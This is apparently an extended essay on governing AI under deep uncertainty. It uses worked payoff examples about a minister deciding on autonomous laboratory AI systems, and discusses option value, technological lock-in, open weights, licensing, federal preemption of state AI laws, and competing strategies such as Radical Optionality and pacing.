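The example favors the interim policy because it assumes that the truth always comes out and nothing goes wrong in the meantime. Suppose instead that the truth comes out only with probability *q*. If it doesn't, the minister falls back on the ban, which is the better permanent policy at even odds. Learning is now worth 40 × *q*. This must exceed 10 for the interim policy to be the better choice, so *q* must be above 0.25.

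The evidence has to be strong enough to change her decision, so a one-in-four chance of getting it is more to ask than it may sound. At these payoffs she prefers permission to a ban only if she puts the optimists' chance of being right above about 56 per cent. A study that would move her from 50 per cent to either 46 or 54 is worth nothing to her, however well it is done, because she would choose the ban in both cases. This is a real worry for AI, because even the best questions from the adversarial collaboration were expected to narrow the gap only slightly.

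Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose that, if the pessimists are right, the interim period has a chance *h* of ending in an irreversible disaster. The minister then gets −200 instead of the 40 she would have had from the ban. At even odds, the interim policy is worth 60 − 120 × *h*, and it beats the ban only if *h* is below 0.25.

At *h* = 0.1 the interim policy is still better at even odds, by 48 to 30, but the range of agreement shrinks to between about 33 and 87 per cent. The lower limit moves much further than the upper one because people who think the pessimists are probably right also think the disaster is more likely. The adviser at 20 per cent now wants the ban, while the adviser at 85 per cent still prefers to wait, but only by a small margin.

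The size of the disaster now matters a lot. If the loss is 2,000 instead of 200, *h* has to be below about 0.03. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about the interim policy because one is thinking of a laboratory fire and the other of human extinction.

Two problems that would each leave the interim policy better than the ban can together make it worse. If the truth comes out only half the time, the policy is worth 40 at even odds. If *h* is 0.1, it is worth 48. Both values are higher than the ban's 30. But if both conditions hold, the policy is worth 28, which is less than the ban. A minister who checks each assumption separately could therefore find that none is fatal and wrongly conclude that the policy is safe.

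The minister also has to be able to act on what she learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats an older warning that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the right to choose later is credible, the possible loss is limited, and the later decision is meaningful. Suppose the interim policy lets hundreds of laboratories install the systems, and they then have a probability *k* of being powerful enough to block a ban. If the pessimists are right and the laboratories block the ban, the minister gets the −60 from permission. At even odds, the interim policy is worth choosing only if *k* is below 0.6.

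The cost of 10 may be too low as well. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that most business investment is largely irreversible and that companies can usually delay it, so they have options too. A company that doesn't know whether the minister will permit or ban its product may build nothing until she decides, which delays the benefits and may also delay the evidence. At even odds, the interim policy is worthwhile at a cost of up to 40, but only if the truth always comes out and waiting is safe.

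Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, go further than these figures justify. They hope to convince anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible that the case for radical efforts to maximise optionality is overwhelmingly strong. But that case also depends on how likely the government is to learn something useful, how dangerous it is to wait, and how much the flexibility costs. Some governments may well calculate that a large effort is justified, but they should stop paying for flexibility once it costs more than it is worth.

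### When the prospect of learning favours commitment

The prospect of learning is always a reason to wait when a planner must develop all of the land or none of it, as in Fisher's version of the model. But most policies come in degrees, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need modifying if the planner can develop any fraction of the land.

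The standard test for such cases comes from Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Suppose the planner takes a first step of size *x* and later, after some news, believes the optimists are right with probability *p*. Let *J*(*x*, *p*) be the best payoff she can still expect at that point. Epstein's condition is about the slope of *J* with respect to *x*, meaning how much a slightly larger first step adds to that payoff:

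- If the slope is a concave function of *p*, better information calls for a smaller first step.
- If the slope is a convex function of *p*, better information calls for a larger first step.
- If it is neither, the condition gives no answer.

This works because learning spreads beliefs out. A planner who starts at 50 per cent and expects good evidence will expect to end up much nearer to 0 or 100. A concave function bends downwards, so its average falls when *p* spreads out, and a larger first step becomes less attractive. A convex function has the opposite effect.

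The prospect of learning can make a larger first step more attractive, because some irreversible spending gives people more choices later. Suppose the minister can spend 12 now on an inspectorate. She can't recover the money, but without inspectors she can't impose emergency controls on laboratories later. The controls would gain 40 if the pessimists are right and lose 40 if the optimists are. At even odds, the controls are worth zero on average if she expects to learn nothing, so the inspectorate would waste 12. But if she expects to learn who is right in time, she will use the controls only when they help. They are then worth 20 on average, and the inspectorate produces a net gain of 8.

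Economists still disagree about how common such exceptions are. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the original result holds more widely than is generally recognised, and that it holds if information is worth more to people who have more flexibility. The inspectorate meets that condition, but the flexibility comes from spending money irreversibly. The paper also finds that the result fails when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time. One reason is that people who expect to learn more also expect to be better provided for later, so they feel able to consume more today, even if that uses up something they cannot replace.

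Climate economists have to weigh two kinds of irreversibility. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a country that replaces its coal plants with wind farms can't get the money back if warming turns out to be milder than it feared, which is a reason to wait. The OECD makes the general point in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both the benefits at stake and the cost of a policy may be irreversible.

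Charles Kolstad modelled both effects in the 1990s and found that the sunk investment tended to matter more. A country that has emitted too much can usually compensate by emitting less later, unless it would need to cut its emissions below zero. Alistair and David Ulph showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) that even a simple model of global warming does not satisfy Epstein's condition, and that the prospect of learning can justify higher emissions today. Their argument is weaker if warming might cross a threshold, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, because emitting less afterwards would not rebuild the ice.

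The minister has a similar problem with the regulator that takes five years to set up. If she starts now and AI stalls, she will have wasted the money. If she waits and AI keeps advancing, companies may have installed systems that no one can withdraw by the time the regulator opens. Neither choice is fully reversible, so she has to compare how much she could lose with each and how likely that loss is.

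### Whether learning comes from waiting or from use

The worked example leaves out how the minister would learn the truth. She could keep the systems out of laboratories while researchers study them, or let some laboratories use them and see what happens. Economists who have modelled the adoption of AI give opposite advice, largely because they make different assumptions about how this learning happens.

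Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, the sectors that can't switch back suffer damage that grows with the technology's power. Every year without a disaster makes the planner slightly more confident that there won't be one, so she should let the technology into the least dangerous sectors first and the others later.

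In their illustration, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 per cent. If it is disastrous, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the planner should take about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

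Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage, and when growth is fast, a short delay makes little difference to the total long-run benefit.

However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed discount rate. The planner discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, barely more than the faster technology's growth rate. Permanent damage that starts at 1 a year and grows at the same rate as the technology has a present value of 1 divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. This is about 71 for the slower technology and 500 for the faster one. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, the figures would be about 29 and 45, and the faster technology would look much less dangerous.

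The new technology also starts out no better than the old one, so sectors lose almost nothing by waiting at first. By their formula, no sector should adopt it for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. The faster technology therefore starts to spread sooner, even though it takes longer to reach every sector. A government that already has a useful AI system would lose more by waiting.

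Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption about learning. His main model has two periods, and people can discover harm in the first only by using the technology. The more they use it, the more likely they are to discover the harm.

Some invented numbers show how this changes the advice. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 40 in each period, but also does damage of 100 if the technology is harmful. The planner thinks there is a 44 per cent chance that it is, and she values gains and losses in the second period at 90 per cent of those in the first. On average, full use loses 4 a period, so if she couldn't learn anything, she would keep the technology out. But suppose she can withdraw it, and will learn from full use in the first period whether it is harmful. She expects to lose 4 in that period, but she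 has a 56 per cent chance of finding that the technology is safe and gaining 40 in the next. That chance is worth about 20 after discounting, so she should adopt the technology at once, even though she expects it to do slightly more harm than good.

If she can't withdraw it, full use is a bad bet, because she may suffer the damage in both periods. With these numbers, she does best to start at about 42 per cent of full use and expand if no harm appears, though this is only slightly better than keeping it out altogether.

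Gans compares what planners should do in the first period with what they would do if they could not learn. An optimistic planner is one who, on present evidence, expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| How the planner learns | If she can reverse adoption | If she cannot reverse adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic; a pessimist may adopt faster |
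| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Adopt more slowly if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

The case for delay is therefore strongest when people can study the danger without releasing the technology and can't withdraw the technology once it is released. Gans thinks many of AI's harms are hard to assess before real deployment. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. Acemoglu and Lensman had already argued that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they also say that early use might help people learn, and they leave that question for later work.

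Both positions are reasonable for some harms. Researchers can test in a controlled study whether an AI model helps novices make a virus, and releasing the model to find out would be reckless. But they cannot learn in a laboratory what happens to a country's schools when every pupil has an AI tutor for ten years. Gans's model is least convincing for disasters, because it assumes that people who discover the harm can still decide what to do next. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. This is more cautious than a simple reading of his table suggests.

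In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company scales up a technology that it can't scale back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator does, but it may care less about harm to other people or keep more of the gains. Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets the limit at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows so far, and revises it as evidence arrives. The company is free to go more slowly. If it holds back because it has private reasons to expect bad news, society benefits too.

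Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's, within the model's limits. But the guarantee doesn't cover a regulator who starts with the wrong odds. To calculate the limit, the regulator needs a probability that the technology is harmful, and the minister's advisers disagree about that probability.

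The minister may also learn very little by waiting unless someone does the research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research. He separates the danger of operating the current model from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause stops only the second, so the *h* in the minister's example doesn't fall to zero.

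Gan's scenario limits the risk of catastrophe to about 1 per cent a month. To keep the most capable model within that limit, safety research has to halve the monthly risk nearly six times. At his central estimate of how productive that research is, this takes at least 17 months, even if the company uses all its computing power for it. The company has 30 months before a rival catches up. If the research is less than about 57 per cent as productive as he estimates, no policy can meet both the limit and the deadline.

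One plan that meets both is to do only safety research at first and then resume development. It needs research to be about 70 per cent as productive as Gan's central estimate. Even then, it leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services. These figures, including the 75 per cent, rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The figures still show why the minister should ask what researchers would do during a pause before she agrees to one.

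The minister could combine staged adoption with learning from use in her laboratories. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that regulators let less dangerous sectors decide for themselves whether to adopt the technology, and keep it out of the others until the risk has fallen. She could license unsupervised AI systems to test paints and alloys now, and keep them out of virus research. Mistakes with paint would do little harm, and she would start to learn how the systems behave. But this would help her decide about virus research only if the same faults show up in both fields. She would learn from two uneventful years of paint testing whether the systems follow instructions and keep accurate records, but almost nothing about whether they could help someone make a more dangerous virus.

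## Deciding which options to keep open

If the minister licenses AI systems for paints and alloys first, she keeps her options on virus research open but closes others. The licensed laboratories will let technicians go, sign contracts with whichever AI companies are ready first, and lobby for the scheme to continue. Licensing nobody would leave those choices open, but some laboratories might move abroad, where she would have no say over how they use AI. She can't keep every option, so she has to find out which ones each policy would close off.

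She can ask four questions about each policy:

1. What will it change, apart from the law itself?
2. How much would it cost to undo each of those changes, and how long would it take?
3. Who would have the power to undo them, and would they want to?
4. Which alternatives would disappear if she adopted the policy, and which would disappear if she didn't?

The change that takes longest to undo usually matters most. Replacing the supervisors lost when doctoral programmes close might take ten years, and only the universities could do it. That would be too late if advisers expect research to change within three years.

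She can keep the answer to the fourth question short by including only options that at least one adviser would want in a future that adviser takes seriously.

### How a path becomes hard to leave

Chance alone can lock people into one technology. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows this with a model in which a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose laboratories choose between two AI systems, A and B, one at a time and in random order. Half think A is better by 5 points, and half think B is. Each earlier user adds 1 point to a system's value, because more people know how to work with it. Once A is 6 users ahead, even a laboratory that prefers B will choose A, and so will every laboratory after it. B could win in the same way. On average, one system is locked in after 36 laboratories have chosen.

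Early on, the minister could change the result by paying a few laboratories. By the time A is 60 users ahead, she would have to offer more than 55 points to each laboratory that already prefers B. The winner may also be the worse technology. If each user added 2 points to B and only 1 to A, B would be worth about twice as much as A after a hundred users, but everyone would still end up with A if the first six laboratories happened to prefer it.

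*Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (Robin Cowan, 1990) describes how one reactor design came to dominate nuclear power. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, a design the US Navy developed for submarines. When electricity companies started buying reactors, light water had a long head start over designs that used gas or heavy water, and its manufacturers sold early plants at a loss to gain experience. By the time the rivals were ready, light water was entrenched. Cowan thought it was probably not the best design, but this is hard to prove because no rival received as much development.

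Sunk investment, money that a buyer can't get back, also keeps people on a path. Suppose two types of laboratory equipment each cost 3 a year to buy, but the old type costs 6 a year to run and the new type costs 4. A new laboratory would choose the new type, which costs 7 a year in total instead of 9. A laboratory that has already paid for the old type would keep it, because running it costs 6 a year and switching would cost 7.

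Companies that profit from a policy will defend it, and a few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of people who each lose a little. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, but none had shipped. At that point, the government could still have reversed its decision and faced only a dispute with the companies, but it couldn't have recovered the chips after delivery.

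The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that lock-in often does much harm. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they re-examined the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, which people supposedly still use even though the Dvorak keyboard is faster. The best-known evidence for Dvorak came from a wartime Navy trial in which the keyboard's inventor seems to have been involved, and a more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in switching. They also point out that the owner of a better technology can profit by subsidising its first users until it catches up. The reactor manufacturers used such subsidies, but for the design that was already ahead.

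In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a bad outcome shows a market has failed only if people could have known better at the time and done something about it. They think such cases are rare. This is a good reason not to blame markets for every poor standard, but it is less reassuring for the minister, because she is worried about mistakes that nobody can foresee. She can limit the damage from such mistakes by paying in advance for a way out. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, though, she may not need to do this often. She can leave the matter alone when laboratories can switch systems cheaply or an owner can fund a better alternative.

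### Publishing model weights

A company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, lets anyone download the model and run it. Once people have copies, neither the company nor any government can delete them all. The company can also no longer see how people use the model, cut off someone who misuses it, or make sure that every copy gets a safety fix.

A company that keeps the weights private can still publish them next year, just as Fisher's planner can still build on wild land. But until it does, outside researchers can't examine the model as closely. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say that open models may help research on AI's risks, while closed ones may make it easier to monitor how people use AI. The minister would therefore lose some evidence with either choice.

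The benefit of waiting depends on how soon someone else will publish a similar model. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, and a comparable open model will appear in six months whatever the first model's developer does. If the hospitals can fix the flaws in four months, a six-month delay could prevent most of the harm. If they need two years, the delay will do much less good, and the minister should concentrate on helping them work faster.

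The gap is short partly because companies choose to publish. If several of them waited, it might grow from six months to a year, but the minister can't make foreign companies wait.

Thieves can take the decision away from the minister by stealing a model's weights. Winter and Bullock point out that a laboratory with secure weights can delay releasing a dangerous model, but the delay won't keep the model from a foreign power that has already stolen the weights. Better security is therefore useful to the minister even if she later decides that the company should publish.

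A permanent ban on open weights would close options too. A later government could repeal it, but by then the research groups and small companies that depended on open models might have shut down. Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's output) but says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted by Willison). A less drastic rule than a ban would make developers test their most capable models for a fixed period before publishing the weights. That would preserve the option to publish and give defenders some time to prepare.

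### Licensing AI developers

Repealing a law that requires companies to have a licence before they develop advanced AI may not restore the market, even though a law looks easier to undo than publication. Suppose ten companies could build advanced models, but the licence is so expensive that only three apply. The other seven dismiss their research teams. The remaining three now have a reason to defend the rules that keep competitors out, and legislators will consult them about repeal. If the rules are repealed after ten years, a new company will have to compete with three that have been the only developers throughout that time.

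Kapoor and Narayanan also expect licensing to spread. They argue that a government can't keep powerful AI away from dangerous people unless it restricts both open models and access to closed ones, so it would keep asking for more control as AI improves. They want supporters of licensing to say in advance where they would stop.

The demand is fair, but the essay's own historical examples are mixed. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, which shows that a government can retreat from controls on a technology. But the terrorist attacks that followed the invention of dynamite led to an expansion of FBI surveillance, which the public accepted.

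US officials already hold back some AI models without a formal licensing law. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Holding back one model for a few weeks is fairly easy to reverse, but it would be harder to undo a system in which officials decide, without published standards, which companies get early access.

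The United States may be moving towards such a system. Executive Order 14409 lets the government select "trusted partners", but an article in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* says that this status has no established criteria. A company that officials turn down can't tell what to change. The article recommends that the government's standards institute publish criteria based on what a partner has to do. If the minister introduces licences, she could also publish such criteria and license every company that meets them, so that new competitors can still enter the market.

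### Overriding state laws

In 2025, the US Congress nearly closed a different set of options with a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Congress could have repealed the moratorium later, but probably wouldn't have. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so they think the moratorium would have been hard to reverse and unlikely to be followed by federal rules. The country would have lost state transparency laws, such as those in California and New York, and the chance to learn from them. If Congress leaves the states alone, it can still override their laws once it has written a national standard. Winter and Bullock add that a later version of the moratorium would have lasted five years and applied only to states that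 accepted certain broadband funds. But by some of the forecasts above, AI could automate most research within five years.

Supporters of a single national rule worry about a patchwork of conflicting state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It also estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Matt Schruers, who heads the group, is more convincing when he notes that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Such conflicts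 are a good reason to override the specific laws involved, but they don't justify a ban on nearly all state AI laws.

Since the vote, the White House has tried to override state laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws that conflict with them. Critics say neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. By the end of November, none of these efforts had produced a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

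Some states have weakened or abandoned AI rules anyway. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. In Utah, a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents passed a House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The next president could revoke the executive order in a day, but Colorado and Utah would still lack what they would have learned from these rules in the meantime.

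In Congress, the proposals have become narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would preempt (override) state AI laws for three years. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposed the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", said Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, at a debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. If research becomes automated in 2027 or 2028, a state that has to wait until 2029 would be too late to prepare for it, just as it would be under a permanent ban.

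In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would have stopped states from adding to those developers' duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed to let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed by 1 December. Governors of both parties have also asked Congress to leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

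Trahan's version, a federal minimum, would be easier to correct than a freeze if Congress proved too lenient, because any state could tighten its own rules, but no easier if Congress proved too strict, because no state could go below the minimum. Companies might still face many sets of rules, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

### Four strategies for AI

Four recent strategies aim to keep different options open. Winter and Bullock call theirs Radical Optionality. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and adapt to harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI. *Pacing the Frontier* is a July 2026 open letter from employees of leading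 AI companies who want governments to be able to control the speed of AI development.

| Strategy | Options it protects | Options it gives up or endangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radical Optionality | Well-informed regulation later | Strict limits on AI companies now |
| Resilience | Competition, open models and a choice of regulators | Keeping very powerful AI in a few hands |
| AGI Rideout | Responding to a rival's progress without war or an all-out race | Slowing AI development |
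| Pacing | Slowing all the leading developers together | Letting each company or country go as fast as it likes |

Radical Optionality rests on four assumptions. Transformative AI could arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Finally, governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later.

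Most of their measures would give governments information or people who can interpret it. Companies would report on their most advanced models, and independent auditors would check the reports. Employees who disclosed serious dangers would have legal protection even if no one had broken the law. Governments would test models themselves, hire more experts, and set security standards to prevent theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

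Some people argue that governments should spend almost unlimited sums on a measure that has even a 5 per cent chance of helping. But almost any measure has that chance, so a minister can't use this rule to decide which one to fund first.

The fourth assumption is also a problem for their advice, because a government that needs years to prepare may be too late, like the regulator that takes five years to set up. Winter and Bullock accept that strict rules may be necessary once transformative AI is imminent. A minister who thinks it might already be imminent would need some simple rules now, even if she expects to replace them with better ones.

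Libertarians object that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. In a July restatement of the strategy, Bullock (2026) admits he can't promise that it won't. He replies that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may be better off with a government that knows how to write it. He and Winter also rely on elected politicians to supervise the regulators, and they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because such powers could be abused. They cite the US Department of War, which they think punished Anthropic over a contract by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies.

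The objection is weakest against whistleblower protection, which gives officials no power over a company. It is stronger against government testing. The officials who held back GPT-5.6 did so because of what they thought it could do, so better tests may well lead to more restrictions. Whether those restrictions do good or harm depends on whether the officials are right about the danger. Supervision by politicians may also be a weak safeguard when they want to misuse the power themselves.

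Narayanan and Kapoor propose four groups of measures. They expect three to help however AI develops. One protects institutions such as the free press, another builds up research and government expertise, and the third includes early warning systems and defences against known risks. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would help stop a bioterrorist whether or not AI had advised him. The fourth promotes competition, open models and a variety of regulators. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

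A government can stop future releases of open models, but it can't withdraw a model that is already public. The advice not to commit to one path therefore works for competition policy, which officials can revise, but works much less well for open models if the danger comes from one that has already been released.

In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they prefer resilience to what they call extraordinary intervention. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. Each of these features means the intervention needs stronger justification. A licensing requirement for AI developers usually has the first two, and an emergency order to withdraw a model could have all three.

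Resilience avoids these problems but needs many organisations to cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is not good at this, and that it has taken little concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support. They warn that if the government doesn't improve, it may have to resort to the extraordinary measures they oppose. The minister should therefore ask whether hospitals and power companies are strengthening their defences, because she can't count on resilience to replace restrictions if they aren't.

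Frelinger and Mueller argue in *AGI Rideout* that countries are in a dangerous race because they believe the first to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, so that it doesn't have to win the race or persuade China to slow down. The plan's main advantage is that it needs no agreement with China. But China may not believe the new military capabilities are defensive, which could make an agreement harder to reach later. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, which might reduce that risk.

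The signatories of the pacing letter want an option that doesn't exist yet. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so each one keeps going even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading laboratories as being in this position. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that they did not ask for a slowdown now.

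Willison lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. To meet their request, AI companies could let outside evaluators work inside them or agree on a common pace, or governments could negotiate limits. A company could let evaluators in on its own, but the other two steps need agreement between rivals.

Tools for pacing development are like the inspectorate in that the minister would pay for them now to have a choice later. But they would be easier to misuse than a reporting rule, since a government that can slow every developer may be able to slow only the ones it dislikes. The companies that signed also have an interest in these tools, because a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would help the leaders stay ahead.

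### What the strategies share and where they conflict

The four strategies overlap most on information and preparation. Winter and Bullock want transparency, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor. Pacing would need the same information, because nobody can slow development to an agreed speed without knowing how fast it is going. Resilience is central to both Narayanan and Kapoor's programme and AGI Rideout. Other RAND researchers argue that resilience could give a country an advantage over its rivals if AI accidents become more common.

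The minister can start with these shared measures without deciding which of her advisers is right. The measures still need money, staff and time in the legislature, so she has to decide which to do first. Reporting and hiring should come early, because she will need their results to make most of her other decisions.

Strategies for governing AI conflict over whether a government should be able to stop AI development. A government can reduce this conflict by separating the ability to observe from the power to intervene. Officials could learn to track large training runs now, while the legislature keeps the power to decide whether to limit them. The government might pay for monitoring it never needs, and a later government might misuse it. The legislature would also still have to act quickly if limits were needed.

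Open models allow no similar compromise once they are public. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available so that people can defend themselves and no small group controls it. But pacing works only if a few developers are far enough ahead that slowing them slows everyone. Each powerful open model gives more people a starting point for further development, and no later agreement can take it away. The minister can therefore encourage open models whose abilities are already widely available, since another one changes little. The minister can ask for a delay only when a new model would give the public a dangerous ability for the first time.

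## Comparing policies without agreed probabilities

The minister still has to decide what to do about AI systems that run laboratory experiments without human supervision. When she compared permanent permission, a permanent ban and an interim policy, the best choice depended on the odds that the optimists were right, and her advisers disagree about those odds. Decision theorists have devised rules that don't require odds, but she would choose different policies depending on which rule she used.

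### Four rules and one decision

In one version of the example, the interim period has a 10 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible disaster if the pessimists are right. The interim policy is then worth 90 if the optimists are right and an average of 6 if the pessimists are.

| Policy | Optimists right | Pessimists right | Average at even odds | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
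| Permission | 100 | −60 | 20 | −60 | 100 |
| Ban | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Interim policy | 90 | 6 | 48 | 6 | 34 |

Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. If the optimists are right, the ban is worth 20 and permission would have been worth 100, so the ban has a regret of 80.

The minister could use any of these rules:

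- Expected value with pooled probabilities: combine the advisers' odds into one figure and choose the policy with the highest average payoff.
- Maximin: look only at each policy's worst payoff and choose the policy whose worst is best.
- Minimax regret: choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.
- Robust satisficing: decide what counts as good enough, then choose the policy that achieves it in as many futures as possible.

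If she pools the odds at fifty-fifty, the interim policy has the highest expected value, at 48. It is also her choice under minimax regret, because its maximum regret, 34, is the lowest. Under maximin, she would choose the ban, because its worst outcome, 20, is better than the worst outcome of any other policy. The case for flexibility therefore depends partly on which decision rule she uses.

Writers on deep uncertainty tend to favour a rule called robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose it in *What Makes A Good Decision?* as a replacement for maximising expected value when probabilities are too uncertain to trust. The rule doesn't help much when there are only two futures. If the minister requires a payoff of at least 30, each policy passes in one future and fails in the other.

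She can get a finer answer by varying the chance that the optimists are right from 0 to 100 per cent and working out over how much of that range each policy has a good enough average payoff.

| Payoff she requires | Permission | Ban | Interim policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50% of the range | 100% | 83% |
| 30 | 44% | 50% | 71% |
| 40 | 38% | 0% | 60% |

If 20 is good enough, she should choose the ban. If she requires 30 or 40, she should choose the interim policy. Under this rule, the choice depends on the standard she sets rather than on the odds, and her advisers may disagree about the standard too.

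### What can go wrong with each rule

A minister who maximises expected value may take a large risk for a small gain. Suppose she settles on a 90 per cent chance that the optimists are right. Permission is then worth 84 and the interim policy about 82, so she permits the systems for a gain of about 2. If the adviser who said 20 per cent had the better estimate, permission is worth −28 and the interim policy about 23, so her choice is worse by about 51.

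A policymaker can at least check how much her choice depends on the weight she gives each adviser. One of her advisers puts the chance at 20 per cent and the other at 85. She would still prefer the interim policy if she trusted the pessimistic adviser four times as much as the optimistic one, or if she ignored the pessimistic adviser completely.

Maximin has the cruder fault of comparing policies only by their worst cases. Under this rule the minister chooses the ban, giving up 70 in the optimists' world to gain 14 in the worst case. She would choose it even if the interim policy were worth a million in the optimists' world.

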